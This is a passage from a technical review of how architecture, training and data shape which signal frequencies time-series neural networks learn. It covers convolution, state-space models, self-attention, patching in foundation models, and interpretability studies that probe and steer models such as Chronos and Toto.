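More generally, the units of the frequency errors are unclear. By Parseval's theorem, the errors over all frequencies should rank the forecasters in the same order as the errors over time steps, but TimesNet has by far the smallest error over all frequencies, while FITS has a smaller error than TimesNet over time steps. The frequency errors must therefore involve some scaling that isn't clear from the label "RMSE", and one can't safely compare the bands with each other without knowing it.

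Even with clear units, the table would show only the forecasters' error at the end of training, not how fast they learn. That error can be large at a frequency because the signal there is unpredictable. Suppose a series is a fixed daily cycle plus independent noise. A perfect forecaster reproduces the cycle and predicts nothing else. Its relative error is close to 0 at the daily frequency and 1 at every frequency that contains only noise, though it has nothing left to learn there. If the fast part of the ETTh2 readings is mostly noise, even the best possible forecaster would show the pattern in the table.

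If training stops early, the final errors can partly reflect how fast each frequency was learned. Sun and colleagues mention that forecasters trained on ETTh1, a closely related dataset, typically converge after about eight passes through the data. By then they might not have fully learned the frequencies they learn slowly. To find out, one would record the error in each frequency band throughout training, as Piao and colleagues did for their synthetic series, and compare it with the lowest error any forecaster could achieve in that band.

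## How architecture decides which frequencies get through

A model's design can favour some signal frequencies before training begins. For example, a layer that averages neighbouring samples weakens high frequencies. This effect is separate from spectral bias, which comes from gradient descent, and from the bias toward high-power frequencies, which comes from the data.

### Kernels, stride and pooling

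Convolution is the simplest case, because every kernel has a frequency response. For a kernel with $m$ weights it is

$$H(\omega)=\sum_{n=0}^{m-1}h_n e^{-i\omega n},$$

where $\omega$ runs from 0 for a constant to $\pi$ for a wave that alternates at every sample. The weights ¼, ½, ¼ have a response of size $(1+\cos\omega)/2$, which falls from 1 at the slowest frequency to 0 at the fastest. Flipping the signs of the two outer weights gives $(1-\cos\omega)/2$, which rises from 0 to 1. The same layer can hold either kernel, so convolution as such favours neither end of the spectrum. That depends on the weights, which training can change.

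Kernel length limits how finely a layer can separate frequencies. Suppose the data are hourly and we want the daily cycle without the constant level or the twelve-hour cycle. A kernel of 24 weights, $h_n=\cos(2\pi n/24)$, does this exactly. A kernel needs at least four weights to block both unwanted components, and up to scaling the only four-weight kernel that does so is 1, −2.73, 2.73, −1. Its response is 0.052 to the daily cycle and 7.46 to the fastest wave, 143 times larger, so a little noise would hide the daily cycle. To separate two waves cleanly, a kernel of $m$ weights needs their frequencies to differ by roughly $1/m$ cycles per sample. Slow cycles have frequencies that are close together, so separating them takes a long kernel. Dilation and stacked layers let a network cover more samples, but we need experiments to find out what depth does in trained classifiers.

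Stride is the number of samples a kernel moves between outputs. A stride of 2 skips every other output, which can make different waves look identical. If we keep only the 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. readings of the household series 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, 5, 1, we get 5, 5, 5, 5. The daily wave vanishes because it crosses zero at those hours, and the twelve-hour wave looks like a kilowatt of constant use on top of the true mean of 4. Keeping the noon and midnight readings instead gives 5, 1, 5, 1, with a mean of 3. Aliasing is this effect, in which coarse sampling makes a fast wave look like a slow one.

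Pooling merges neighbouring outputs. Average pooling over pairs turns the household series into 5, 3, 5, 3, which has the correct mean because averaging removes the twelve-hour wave before it can alias. Max pooling keeps the larger value of each pair and returns 5, 5, 5, 5, so the midnight dip disappears. Because max pooling isn't linear, it has no frequency response.

Many convolutional classifiers average each channel over the whole series just before the final layer. Averaging a convolution's output directly would leave only its constant level, but a ReLU usually comes first. The average of $\max(0,A\cos\theta)$ over whole cycles is $A/\pi$, which depends on the wave's amplitude but not its phase. A kernel tuned to the ten-cycle rhythm in a scalp recording, followed by a ReLU and a global average, therefore computes a frequency feature, a single number that depends on the strength of that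 rhythm.

### State-space models

A state-space layer is also a convolution, but its kernel is as long as the series and a few parameters generate all of it. Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, analyse the usual form, in which an input $u(t)$ drives a hidden state $x(t)$:

$$x'(t)=Ax(t)+Bu(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)+Du(t).$$

In most such models $A$ is diagonal, with complex entries $a_j=-r_j+i\omega_j$ called poles. The transfer function gives the layer's response to a wave of angular frequency $s$:

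$$G(is)=D+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{c_j}{is-a_j}=D+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{c_j}{r_j+i(s-\omega_j)}.$$

Here $c_j$ is the product of the matching entries of $B$ and $C$. Each term is a resonator that responds most strongly at $s=\omega_j$, and a smaller $r_j$ makes its peak narrower.

The usual starting values come from a scheme called HiPPO. Its original idea was that the hidden state should store a polynomial approximation of the input's past, and a polynomial with few terms can follow only slow movements. The common version sets

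$$a_j=-\tfrac12+i(-1)^j\lfloor j/2\rfloor\pi,$$

so the pole frequencies are 0, π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on, and $n$ states reach only about $n\pi/2$. With 64 states and a time step of 0.01, the fastest pole corresponds to a cycle of 6.7 samples under the discretisation that Yu, Lyu and colleagues use. About 70% of the frequency range lies beyond it.

Waves in that range still get through, because $D$ passes every frequency equally. But the response is nearly flat far from all the poles, so the layer can't treat one fast wave differently from another. Yu, Lyu and colleagues call this the frequency bias of a state-space model. To demonstrate it, they had S4D, a widely used diagonal model, estimate the amplitudes of three superposed waves with frequencies 1, 16 and 256. Its estimates were much better for the slowest wave than for the fastest.

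Training could in principle move the poles to higher frequencies. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to a pole's frequency is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\omega_j}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial G(is)}\,K_j(s)\,ds,$$

where $K_j(s)$ describes how the response at $s$ changes when the pole moves. Moving a pole mostly changes the response nearby, so $K_j(s)$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/s^2$. Errors at distant frequencies barely affect the gradient.

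A small example shows how this traps a pole. A model with one pole had to match a response with a large peak at −50, a peak 25 times smaller at +50, and ripples near zero. In this set-up, each peak's pull on the pole falls with the cube of the distance between them. A pole that started above 24.5 moved to the small peak because it was closer. A pole that entered the ripples got stuck there, although their amplitude was only 5% of the small peak's.

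On a real task, Yu, Lyu and colleagues trained S4D for 100 passes to classify small photographs presented as sequences of pixels. The pole frequencies shifted by only 1.43% on average. Training probably missed better positions, because a smaller model on a greyscale version of the task was most accurate when the researchers multiplied its starting frequencies by 4. The decay rates $r_j$ changed by about a thousand times their starting size. A larger $r_j$ broadens a resonator, which can extend its response to faster waves but can't separate them from one another.

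Yu, Lyu and colleagues propose two remedies: multiplying the starting frequencies by a constant $\alpha$, and multiplying the transfer function by $(1+|s|)^\beta$. A positive $\beta$ gives fast waves more weight in the output and in the gradient, where $K_j$ now falls as $s^{-2+\beta}$. To test both remedies, they trained S4D without $D$ to reproduce photographs of faces, row by row, and then added stripes to the images. Horizontal stripes become slow waves in the pixel sequence, and vertical stripes become fast ones. The table shows how many times better the model preserved the slow stripes than the fast ones.

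| Frequency scaling $\alpha$ | $\beta=-1$ | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44,630,000 | 119,800 | 174 |
| 1 (default) | 491,200 | 17,580 | 57 |
| 10 | 96,540 | 607 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.0038 | 0.000006 |

Values below 1 mean that the preference reversed. Tuning both settings raised S4D's average accuracy on the Long-Range Arena, six tasks with long sequences of text, symbols and pixels, from 84.9% to 88.3%. On the greyscale photographs, a $\beta$ of −0.5 beat the default of 0, so more high-frequency response isn't always better. The useful range of $\alpha$ also has an upper limit, because a pole too fast for the sampling rate to capture contributes nothing.

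Mamba state-space models have no fixed frequency response, because their update depends on the input. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, point out that the states of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 only decay, which puts every pole at zero frequency. Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of state values by an angle it computes from the input. It scored 100% on parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, compared with 3% without rotation and 4% with a fixed rotation. A fixed rotation corresponds to a fixed pole frequency, so the benefit came from varying the angle rather than from tuning the model to a signal frequency. Liang and Song tested state tracking and language, so it remains open whether Mamba-3 follows fast waves in time series better than its predecessors.

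A filter's preference can also offset the data's. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, prove that when the input has equal power at all frequencies, a linear state-space layer needs the fewest examples where $|H(\omega)|^2$ is largest. For a long stationary series with power spectrum $S(\omega)$, the corresponding quantity is approximately

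$$|H(\omega)|^2\,S(\omega).$$

For the drifting series $x(t)=0.9\,x(t-1)+\text{noise}$, a kernel with weights 1 and −0.9 has $|H(\omega)|^2=1.81-1.8\cos\omega$, which equals $1/S(\omega)$. The filtered series therefore has equal power at every frequency, and a linear forecaster that received it would learn all frequencies at the same speed.

### Self-attention as an average

Researchers often describe self-attention as a low-pass filter, meaning one that keeps slow waves and weakens fast ones. In each attention layer, position $i$ receives a weighted average of the values $z_j$ at all $n$ positions:

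$$z_i'=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}z_j,\qquad a_{ij}>0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}=1.$$

The softmax function guarantees both conditions on the weights. An average lies between the smallest and largest values in it, so the spread between the highest and lowest positions can't grow. If every weight is at least $\varepsilon$, the spread must shrink. To see this, split each weight into $\varepsilon$ and a remainder. The $\varepsilon$ parts add the same amount, $\varepsilon\sum_j z_j$, to every position, so only the remainders, which sum to $1-n\varepsilon$, can produce differences. After $\ell$ layers,

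$$\text{spread}_\ell\le(1-n\varepsilon)^\ell\,\text{spread}_0.$$

With 96 positions and weights of at least 0.005, at most 2% of the spread survives six layers.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, prove that in image models, repeated attention leaves only the mean, however the model computes its scores. But they count everything except the mean as "high frequency", so their theorem does not show that attention weakens fast waves more than slow ones. Attention can do the opposite. Suppose each position in the household series gives half its weight to itself and half to the reading twelve hours earlier. The output is 5, 3, 5, 3, which preserves the twelve-hour wave completely and removes the slower daily one. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, but they can come very close to this pattern.

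A Transformer also contains more than averaging. It multiplies the values by learned matrices and, through its residual connections, adds the layer's input back. Wang and colleagues accept that residual connections stop the variation from fading to zero, but argue that it still becomes ever more diluted relative to the mean. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, disagree. They simplify each layer to

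$$X_\ell=X_{\ell-1}+A\,X_{\ell-1}H,$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights and $H$ is the product of the learned value and projection matrices. The layer then multiplies each pattern by $1+\lambda_H\lambda_A$, where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_H$ are eigenvalues of the two matrices. The constant pattern has $\lambda_A=1$. If $\lambda_H$ is −0.5, the layer halves the constant pattern but multiplies a pattern with $\lambda_A=0.1$ by 0.95, so variation between positions grows relative to the mean.

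Dovonon and colleagues also measured how the similarity of features changes with depth in trained models. Features became more alike in image models trained on ImageNet and less alike in a small image model trained on CIFAR. In a language model, the trend fluctuated. Whether a Transformer smooths its features therefore depends on what it has learned.

Several recent designs for time series start from the claim that attention acts as a low-pass filter. *Frequency-Aligned Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2025) assigns slow components to attention and fast ones to convolution. *Dualformer* sends high frequencies to the early layers, where they pass through less attention. *FAiT* (2026) adds a branch that uses $I-A$, the input minus its attention average, as a high-pass filter. Good forecasts from these models wouldn't establish the claim.

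In *Filter then Attend*, Dayag, Tran and Xin (2025) put a learned frequency filter in front of several Transformer forecasters, and report that it helped the models capture high-frequency patterns in synthetic experiments. On the ETTh1 readings, adding the filter to PatchTST, a patch-based forecaster, reduced squared error by 6% to 10% at all four horizons. However, adding a filter to Leddam, another attention-based forecaster, raised the error at every horizon on the same data, by up to 2%. FilterNet, which has a learned filter and no attention, had an error within 4% of the filtered PatchTST's. The filter can evidently be useful, but these results don't show that it works by compensating for attention. Repeating the synthetic experiments with the same filter in front of a model without attention would test this directly.

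One of their base models, iTransformer, applies attention across channels rather than time steps, so the averaging argument doesn't apply to its signal frequencies. Other evidence counts against attention as the main cause. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the low-frequency preference as a trait of specific models, and in their survey two linear forecasters without attention had the same error pattern. In the synthetic experiment by Piao and colleagues, a Transformer forecast the fastest of three waves best when that wave was the strongest, which would be unlikely if the model had a strong built-in low-pass filter.

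### Patches in foundation models

Many time series foundation models apply attention to patches, and this changes which waves an average removes. A wave with a cycle of 16 samples looks the same in every 16-sample patch, so averaging over patches leaves it intact. A wave with a cycle of 15 samples has almost the same frequency, but it starts each patch one fifteenth of a cycle further on. From patch to patch it looks like a slow wave that repeats every 15 patches, which is another case of aliasing, and an equal average over 15 patches cancels it.

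Before attention, an embedding turns each patch $x$ of $k$ values into a vector. Yu, Maddix and colleagues analyse the embedding

$$\phi(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)+b$$

and prove a theorem in two parts. Patches from one narrow frequency band end up in a small subspace, whose effective dimension is at most proportional to the width of the band. Patches from $n$ separate bands spread over a number of dimensions proportional to $n$, so different frequencies occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. The proof relies on the DFT being an orthogonal transformation: waves from separate bands are already perpendicular, and a wide random layer roughly preserves this.

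The orthogonality part of the theorem assumes random weights, so it describes the model before training. The same argument would apply to patches that each contain a single spike at a different position, so it isn't specific to sine waves. It also treats slow and fast patches alike, so the theorem explains how a model can handle frequencies separately, but not why it would prefer the slow ones.

Trained models show this preference. Yu, Maddix and colleagues compared versions of Chronos-Bolt with patch sizes of 1 and 16 on the signal $\sin(8t)+\sin(117t)$ and on other pairs of tones. The version with 16-sample patches largely failed to forecast the faster tone, and the single-sample version did much better. In the large-patch model, the matrices that compute attention scores were aligned with the subspace of slow patches. Scores were far larger for $\sin(8t)$ alone than for $\sin(117t)$ alone,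 so in the mixture the slow tone determined attention, and the model combined patches in which the fast tone was out of phase. Yu and colleagues attribute this to slow components usually carrying the dominant structure in training data. If so, the model learned its preference from the data, and the large patches made that preference possible by separating slow components from fast ones.

When the researchers changed the fast tone to $\sin(128t)$, the same model forecast it much better, despite its higher frequency. They attribute this to 128 being a multiple of 8, which puts the fast tone at the same point in its cycle each time the slow one repeats. The patch length may also explain it. If the tones complete 8 and 128 cycles over a context of 512 or 2,048 samples, the fast tone is identical in every 16-sample patch. A tone of 120 cycles would distinguish the two explanations, since 120 is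 a multiple of 8 but the tone would vary from patch to patch.

Large patches have advantages too. Models with large patches were better at forecasting a slow sine wave mixed with random noise. When the context contained a slow oscillation in one stretch and a fast one in another, large patches also kept the fast oscillation from appearing in the forecast of the slow one.

The effects of other design choices can be mistaken for a frequency preference. The original Chronos sorts values into bins and learns a separate vector for each bin, whereas Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai use continuous functions that map similar values to similar vectors. When a series alternated between large and small oscillations, Chronos followed the small ones much better than the other models did, and the gap widened as the sizes diverged. The continuous models favor large amplitudes, even when all the oscillations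 have the same frequency. The training loss can also affect which frequencies appear in a forecast. If a series jumps at random between 0 and 1, a model trained on squared error predicts something near the average, while Chronos, trained to predict a probability for each bin, predicts 0 or 1. The squared-error forecast has little high-frequency power because the jumps are unpredictable, not because the architecture blocks high frequencies.

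### Which preferences training can undo

A later layer can amplify a wave that an earlier one has weakened, unless the wave has been lost in noise, but it can't separate two waves that stride has made identical. The network can prevent that loss only before the stride, for example by learning one kernel that passes the slow wave and another that passes the fast one, so that each reaches a different channel.

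| Design | Preference for low signal frequencies | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution kernel | None built in | The whole response, within the limits of kernel length |
| Stride | None; fast waves alias | Only what reaches the stride |
| Average pooling | Yes, in its output | Earlier layers can turn amplitudes into averages |
| State-space model with HiPPO | Yes | Output weights and decay rates, but hardly the pole frequencies |
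| Self-attention | Favours the mean, not slow waves in general | Attention pattern, value and projection weights |
| Large patches | Yes, in the foundation models tested | Probably the attention alignment, but not the patch size |

Fixed poles need not lower a state-space model's final accuracy. Chen and Chen estimated from the training data which frequencies best distinguish the classes, and started the poles there. With between 1% and 16% of the training data, a one-layer model's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 72.8% on a set of heartbeat recordings, and from 79.8% to 87.4% on sensor data from chip manufacturing. With all the data, there was no clear benefit: the average effect across seven tasks was −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −14.1 to 7.3. In a deeper model that read handwritten digits pixel by pixel, better starting poles cut the number of passes needed to reach 80% accuracy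 from 34 to 20, but after 100 passes accuracy differed by only 0.12 points. Given enough training, the remaining weights apparently made up for the poor starting frequencies.

Transformers can also correct some of their smoothing if they have a parameter for it. Wang and colleagues gave each attention head a trainable multiplier for everything in its output except the mean. This and a similar change to the features improved image models by up to 1.1%.

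Patch size is the least settled case. Chronos-Bolt with 16-sample patches didn't learn to forecast the fast tone, even after pretraining on a large collection of series. If it failed because slow components dominate that collection, different data should help. One could test this by pretraining the same model on series whose fast components are strongest and checking whether its attention aligns with those instead.

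## Frequency features found inside trained networks

Frequency filters are clearest in networks trained on audio. Before giving a recording to a network, engineers usually convert it into a spectrogram, which shows the power in each frequency band over successive short windows of time. In the 2010s, some researchers skipped this step and trained convolutional networks directly on the waveform.

### Filters learned from raw sound

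Networks that tag pieces of music learned on their own to split raw audio into frequency bands, and some of their features did not depend on the phase of the wave. In *Learning Features of Music from Scratch*, networks trained on 34 hours of labelled recordings to predict which notes are sounding each developed a set of frequency-selective filters that resembles a spectrogram. *Learning Environmental Sounds with End-to-End Convolutional Neural Network* finds that a network trained on everyday noises has a frequency response similar to that of human hearing, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones.

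Every filter has a frequency response, so this evidence counts only if the filters are more selective than random ones. Their length matters here. Suppose a filter has $m$ random Gaussian weights, with $m$ odd. Apart from its response to a constant, its power is spread over $n=(m-1)/2$ frequencies, and the strongest of these holds on average a share of

$$\frac1n\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

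The share is 52% for nine weights, so a short random filter often looks tuned to one frequency. It is 3% for 401 weights, or about 25 milliseconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second. A long filter that resembles a sine wave, with most of its power in a few neighbouring frequencies, therefore almost certainly acquired that shape through training.

Some audio networks use filters of only two or three samples, which are far too short to isolate a musical note. These networks still become sensitive to particular frequencies, but this sensitivity comes from many layers together, so it can't be seen by looking only at the first layer.

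The audio studies support the second of the four senses, filtering. Features that ignore phase also come close to the third, readability, because a band's strength can be read from their values wherever the wave starts. The shape of a filter doesn't show how later layers use its output. A complete set of filters loses no information, so later layers could in principle reconstruct the waveform.

The task also makes frequency filters likely. A musical note is defined mainly by its frequency, and a clip can start at any point in a wave's cycle, so a note detector needs something like the pair of filters in quadrature. These networks show that training can produce frequency features when the labels depend on frequency, but not that networks extract such features from every time series.

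The music taggers, which learned frequency features from raw audio, did no better than the same kind of network given spectrograms. In a 2017 contest on recognising sounds, only two of 200 submissions used raw audio, and neither did well. If networks inherently captured frequency features, spectrograms would have given less of an advantage.

### Depth and the frequency content of activations

Series in the standard classification datasets are much shorter than audio recordings, and their labels have no obvious link to frequency. Zhang and colleagues studied convolutional classifiers on such data with a method they call the Temporal Convolutional Explorer. They started from the observation that a ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) lost accuracy on several time series datasets as they added blocks of layers, whereas deeper networks are usually better at image recognition.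 They examined four datasets closely: two of body movement, one of face outlines turned into series, and one of brain recordings.

The method first takes the Fourier transform of every channel in a layer's output. For a channel with amplitudes $|Z_k|$ at $K$ frequencies, it computes how far the largest amplitude stands out from the rest:

$$p=\frac{\max_k|Z_k|}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_k|Z_k|^2}}.$$

This is 1 if all frequencies are equally strong and $\sqrt K$ if the channel contains only one. The variance of $p$ across a layer's channels is the layer's "focus scale". Zhang and colleagues call a layer a "disturbing convolution" if its focus scale is smaller than the previous layer's, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to such layers. They use the frequency centroid, the average frequency weighted by amplitude, to tell whether a layer's output has shifted towards low or high frequencies.

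The focus scale doesn't measure how broad a range of frequencies a layer responds to, although they interpret a large value that way. In a layer with 64 frequencies where every channel passes a different one, the channels together cover the whole spectrum, but $p=8$ for all of them, so the focus scale is zero. If half the channels instead pass the same single frequency and the other half have a flat spectrum, the values of $p$ are 8 and 1, and the focus scale is 12.25. The focus scale also can't distinguish low frequencies from high ones, because moving a channel's peak from the lowest frequency to the highest leaves $p$ unchanged.

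The claim that deeper layers drift away from low frequencies therefore rests on other evidence, from a ResNet with five blocks in which the centroid was much higher in the later blocks. However, the chart rescales each dataset's centroids to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the shift was. Part of the rise may also have nothing to do with learning, because a ReLU turns a wave of frequency $k$ into a mixture with components at 0, $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and so on, whether or not the network has been trained.

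The experiments on inputs are more informative. Zhang and colleagues split every series at its centroid into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, then trained ResNets of different depths on each part separately. On the high part, test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy at every depth. On the low part, the gap was smaller and tended to shrink with depth, and deeper networks reached a target loss in fewer passes. So the deeper networks could learn from low frequencies when trained on them alone.

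The networks seemed to do worse when given both the high and low frequencies. The researchers started with only the frequencies above the centroid and restored between 5% and 25% of those below it, but the five-block network's accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. They restored frequencies from the centroid downwards, so the slowest ones never came back. The centroid averages 0.26 of the maximum frequency across 159 datasets, and at that value the 25% step restores only the frequencies from about 0.20 to 0.26. The test may reveal more about middle frequencies than about the slow ones that hold most of the power.

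Skipping the layer with the largest drop in focus scale raised accuracy by these amounts:

| Dataset | Type of data | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CricketX | Hand movements | 8.86 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | Brain recordings | 6.60 |
| HAR | Smartphone motion sensors | 4.97 |
| FaceAll | Face outlines | 3.90 |

Zhang and colleagues also skipped each of the other blocks in turn. On all four datasets, the block with the largest drop was the best one to remove. With at least four blocks to choose from, the chance of picking correctly all four times by luck is at most 1 in 256. The focus scale seems to identify harmful blocks on these four datasets, where the five-block network was less accurate than shallower ones.

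On the full collection of 159 datasets, three types of network ranked slightly better in accuracy when they skipped up to two such blocks, but only the savings in parameters and computation were statistically significant. A plain two-block ResNet ranked below the five-block networks with skipping, which is evidence against the idea that skipping helps only by making the network shallower. Skipping randomly chosen blocks would be a more direct test.

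None of this shows that the blocks reduce accuracy by losing low frequencies. The score used to select them doesn't measure which frequencies a layer passes, and a block could reduce accuracy for many other reasons. If the frequency explanation is right, restoring the low frequencies in a harmful block's output, while keeping the block in place, should recover much of the lost accuracy.

### Reading frequencies out of foundation models

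Research on time series foundation models has moved from examining filters to using probes. Pagani and colleagues ran the simplest test, using pure sine waves. In all four decoder blocks of a small Chronos-Bolt, linear probes could tell higher frequency bands from lower ones almost perfectly, with compression scores close to 1. With random labels the scores were zero or below, so the probes weren't memorising. At the output layer, accuracy fell to 96% on average and 86% in the worst case.

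The probes also failed at a few isolated frequencies, including 32, 112, 160 and 224 cycles per 512 samples. Pagani and colleagues attribute this to the 16-sample patches. A wave of 32 cycles, or any multiple of 32, repeats every 16 samples, so all its patches are identical. But the probes worked at 96, which is a multiple of 32, and failed at 112, which isn't.

The way they generated the data offers another explanation. They kept only the distinct windows of each wave, and for a wave of $f$ cycles that leaves at most

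$$\frac{512}{\gcd(f,512)}-1.$$

There are 511 windows for an odd frequency, but only 15 for 32, 96, 160 and 224, and 31 for 112. The researchers divided these few windows among training, validation and test sets, so a few errors could cause a dip in accuracy, and 96 may have avoided one by chance. Drawing the phases at random, as they did in a later experiment, would give every frequency the same number of examples.

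Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion, finding that frequency was among the hardest properties to recover from both the original Chronos and MOMENT, a foundation model trained to fill in missing stretches. They generated seven kinds of synthetic series and used linear probes to try to recover the parameter behind each one, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of a wave. The probes recovered trends, level shifts and the dependence of each value on the previous one fairly well, often by the second layer.

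The two results are compatible. Pagani and colleagues used one clean wave at a time and asked only which frequency band it was in, while Pandey and colleagues mixed several waves with noise and asked for numerical values. A network can distinguish fast waves from slow ones without encoding frequency in a way that lets a linear formula recover its value. The models also differ, and squared errors for a slope and a frequency are hard to compare because their units differ. At the least, frequency does not seem to be the property these models represent most readily.

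A good probe score may also have little to do with training. Yu and colleagues proved that a random embedding already separates frequency bands, so an untrained Chronos-Bolt might pass the band test too.

In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) include this control and several others. They study Toto, a foundation model for measurements from computer systems, such as response times and disk use. They test whether a probe can distinguish series with short sampling intervals from series with medium ones. The sampling interval determines how many samples a daily cycle takes, though it isn't a signal frequency. A second probe predicts the type of measurement, for instance whether a series records a level or a rate.

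The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts every class equally and has a maximum of 1. Each value is the mean over five splits of the series into training and test sets.

| What the classifier receives | Sampling interval | Type of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Toto's activations | 0.766 | 0.545 |
| Raw window (strongest of four models) | 0.633 | 0.498 |
| Toto with its layers in the wrong order | 0.567 | 0.420 |
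| Toto with random weights | 0.547 | 0.398 |
| Toto's activations, with shuffled labels in training | 0.486 | 0.321 |
| Six simple statistics of the last patch | 0.409 | 0.347 |

Random weights achieved about a fifth of the trained model's advantage over shuffled labels for sampling interval and about a third for type of measurement, so the rest depends on training. Toto also beat every model trained on the raw window for both labels, but those models learned from only 500 series and might have caught up with more data. The result reversed for the number of channels in a series, where a raw-window model scored 0.961 and Toto's activations scored 0.471. A pretrained network evidently makes some properties easier to read and others harder, so a probe score means little without such comparisons.

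### Changing the activations

To learn whether a model uses a readable quantity, one has to change it. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, tried to add a rhythm where there was none. They ran many sine waves and many straight lines through MOMENT and Chronos, and took the median activations of each group at every layer $i$. The difference between the medians gives a steering matrix $S_i$, which they added to the activations for a new series:

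$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\lambda S_i.$$

Given a constant series, both models then produced an oscillating output. This worked with $\lambda$ near 1 for MOMENT and near 0.1 for Chronos, but it required changing every position in the series, not just one. The same method could also add a trend, either alone or combined with an oscillation.

This is the most direct evidence that changing activations can make a foundation model produce periodic output. It isn't yet evidence of a frequency feature, because $S_i$ has separate entries for each position and could contain a stored waveform. The formula for the sine waves has no phase term, so all the waves start at the same point in their cycle, which makes a stored waveform more likely. One could check by building one matrix from waves of ten cycles and another from waves of twenty, both with random phases, and measuring the frequency of the output with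 each matrix.

The same method also changed recordings of normal heartbeats into ones that a classifier labels abnormal. Each series in that dataset is a single beat, so normal and abnormal series differ in the beat's shape, not in the heart's rhythm. Steering seems to work for any difference between two groups of series, whether or not it involves frequency.

Pagani and colleagues erased linearly encoded information about whether a wave's frequency was in the upper or lower half of the range. The root-mean-square error in the forecast's strongest frequency rose from 137.7 cycles to at most 140.8. They conclude that the erasure impairs the forecasts and that the information must be spread redundantly across the layers.

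But the intact model was already failing at this task. Always answering 126 cycles, the middle of the range, would give an error of 72, about half the model's. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts were accurate only up to about 25 cycles and collapsed above 130. An experiment can't show much further damage to forecasts this poor. Where the forecasts were accurate, every wave belongs to the lower half, so the erased distinction is of no use. Testing whether the model uses what the probes read would require erasing a distinction within that range, such as above or below 12 cycles.

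The probes distinguished the bands almost perfectly up to 250 cycles, far beyond the point where the forecasts failed. Chronos-Bolt therefore contains readable frequency information that its forecasts don't reflect.

Mavani and colleagues found a similar gap in a test on sudden large deviations (bursts). They replaced part of Toto's final-layer activations with those from a series that was about to have a burst. The probe's prediction of bursts rose as intended, but the forecasts were no burstier than when the replacements came from a randomly chosen series. MOMENT gave a comparable result. The same could happen with a frequency probe, although bursts aren't frequencies.

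### Sparse autoencoders

Probes detect only the properties that researchers choose to test for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that many of these features match coherent temporal patterns. *TimeSAE* reports that strengthening single features in MOMENT changes its output in predictable ways.

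*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) gives the most detailed inventory. Mishra trained autoencoders, each with 8,192 features, at six points in the largest version of the original Chronos, and labelled the features by their correlation with known properties of synthetic series. Early in the encoder, 97 features were labelled as high-frequency and 10 as low-frequency. In the middle, 1,024 were labelled as upward level shifts and only 45 as seasonality. The last encoder layer had 1,439 features for seasonality, 668 for high frequencies and 456 for low ones. About 83% of all features fitted no label. The high-frequency label can also mislead, because a feature that responds to any large jump between neighbouring values would correlate with high frequency.

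Mishra then removed 392 features one at a time, and the forecasts got worse every time. The paper concludes that the model uses every one of them. For the last encoder layer, a simpler explanation is that the removal method itself raised the error. To remove a feature, Mishra replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, minus that feature, and compared the forecast error with that of the original model. In the largest run, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Removing all 200 together was no worse than removing one. Both results would be expected if the features hardly mattered and the imperfect reconstruction caused the increase.

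The effects in the middle of the encoder varied too widely for this explanation. The median increase was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61, so some features there probably matter. That layer contains many level-shift features and few for seasonality, and Mishra infers that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns. This inference is a little too broad, because the forecasts came from a single family of datasets. The study also measured only the size of the forecast error. Testing a frequency feature would require checking whether removing it takes a particular frequency out of the forecast.

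Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, measured the effect of the reconstruction separately. In a one-layer version of the patch-based forecaster PatchTST, swapping in the reconstruction changed the squared error by at most about 3%. Making the ten most active features five times stronger changed the forecasts by an average of only 0.03 standard deviations of the data, so these features evidently have little influence on this small model's forecasts, whatever they represent. Yıldırım also cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in untrained Transformers. Features with plausible names therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network, just as probe results do.

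### Forecasting a rhythm by copying

A model can forecast a periodic series without computing any amplitude or phase, by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the present one and repeating what came next. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, show that parts of Chronos do this. In an attention head, the current position sends out a vector $q$, called the query, and each earlier position $i$ has a vector $k_i$, called its key. If all keys have the same length, the weight on position $i$ is

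$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert q-k_i\rVert^2/2\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2/2\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The head averages the past, giving more weight to positions that resemble the present. If one position matches much better than the rest, the head puts nearly all its weight there and copies.

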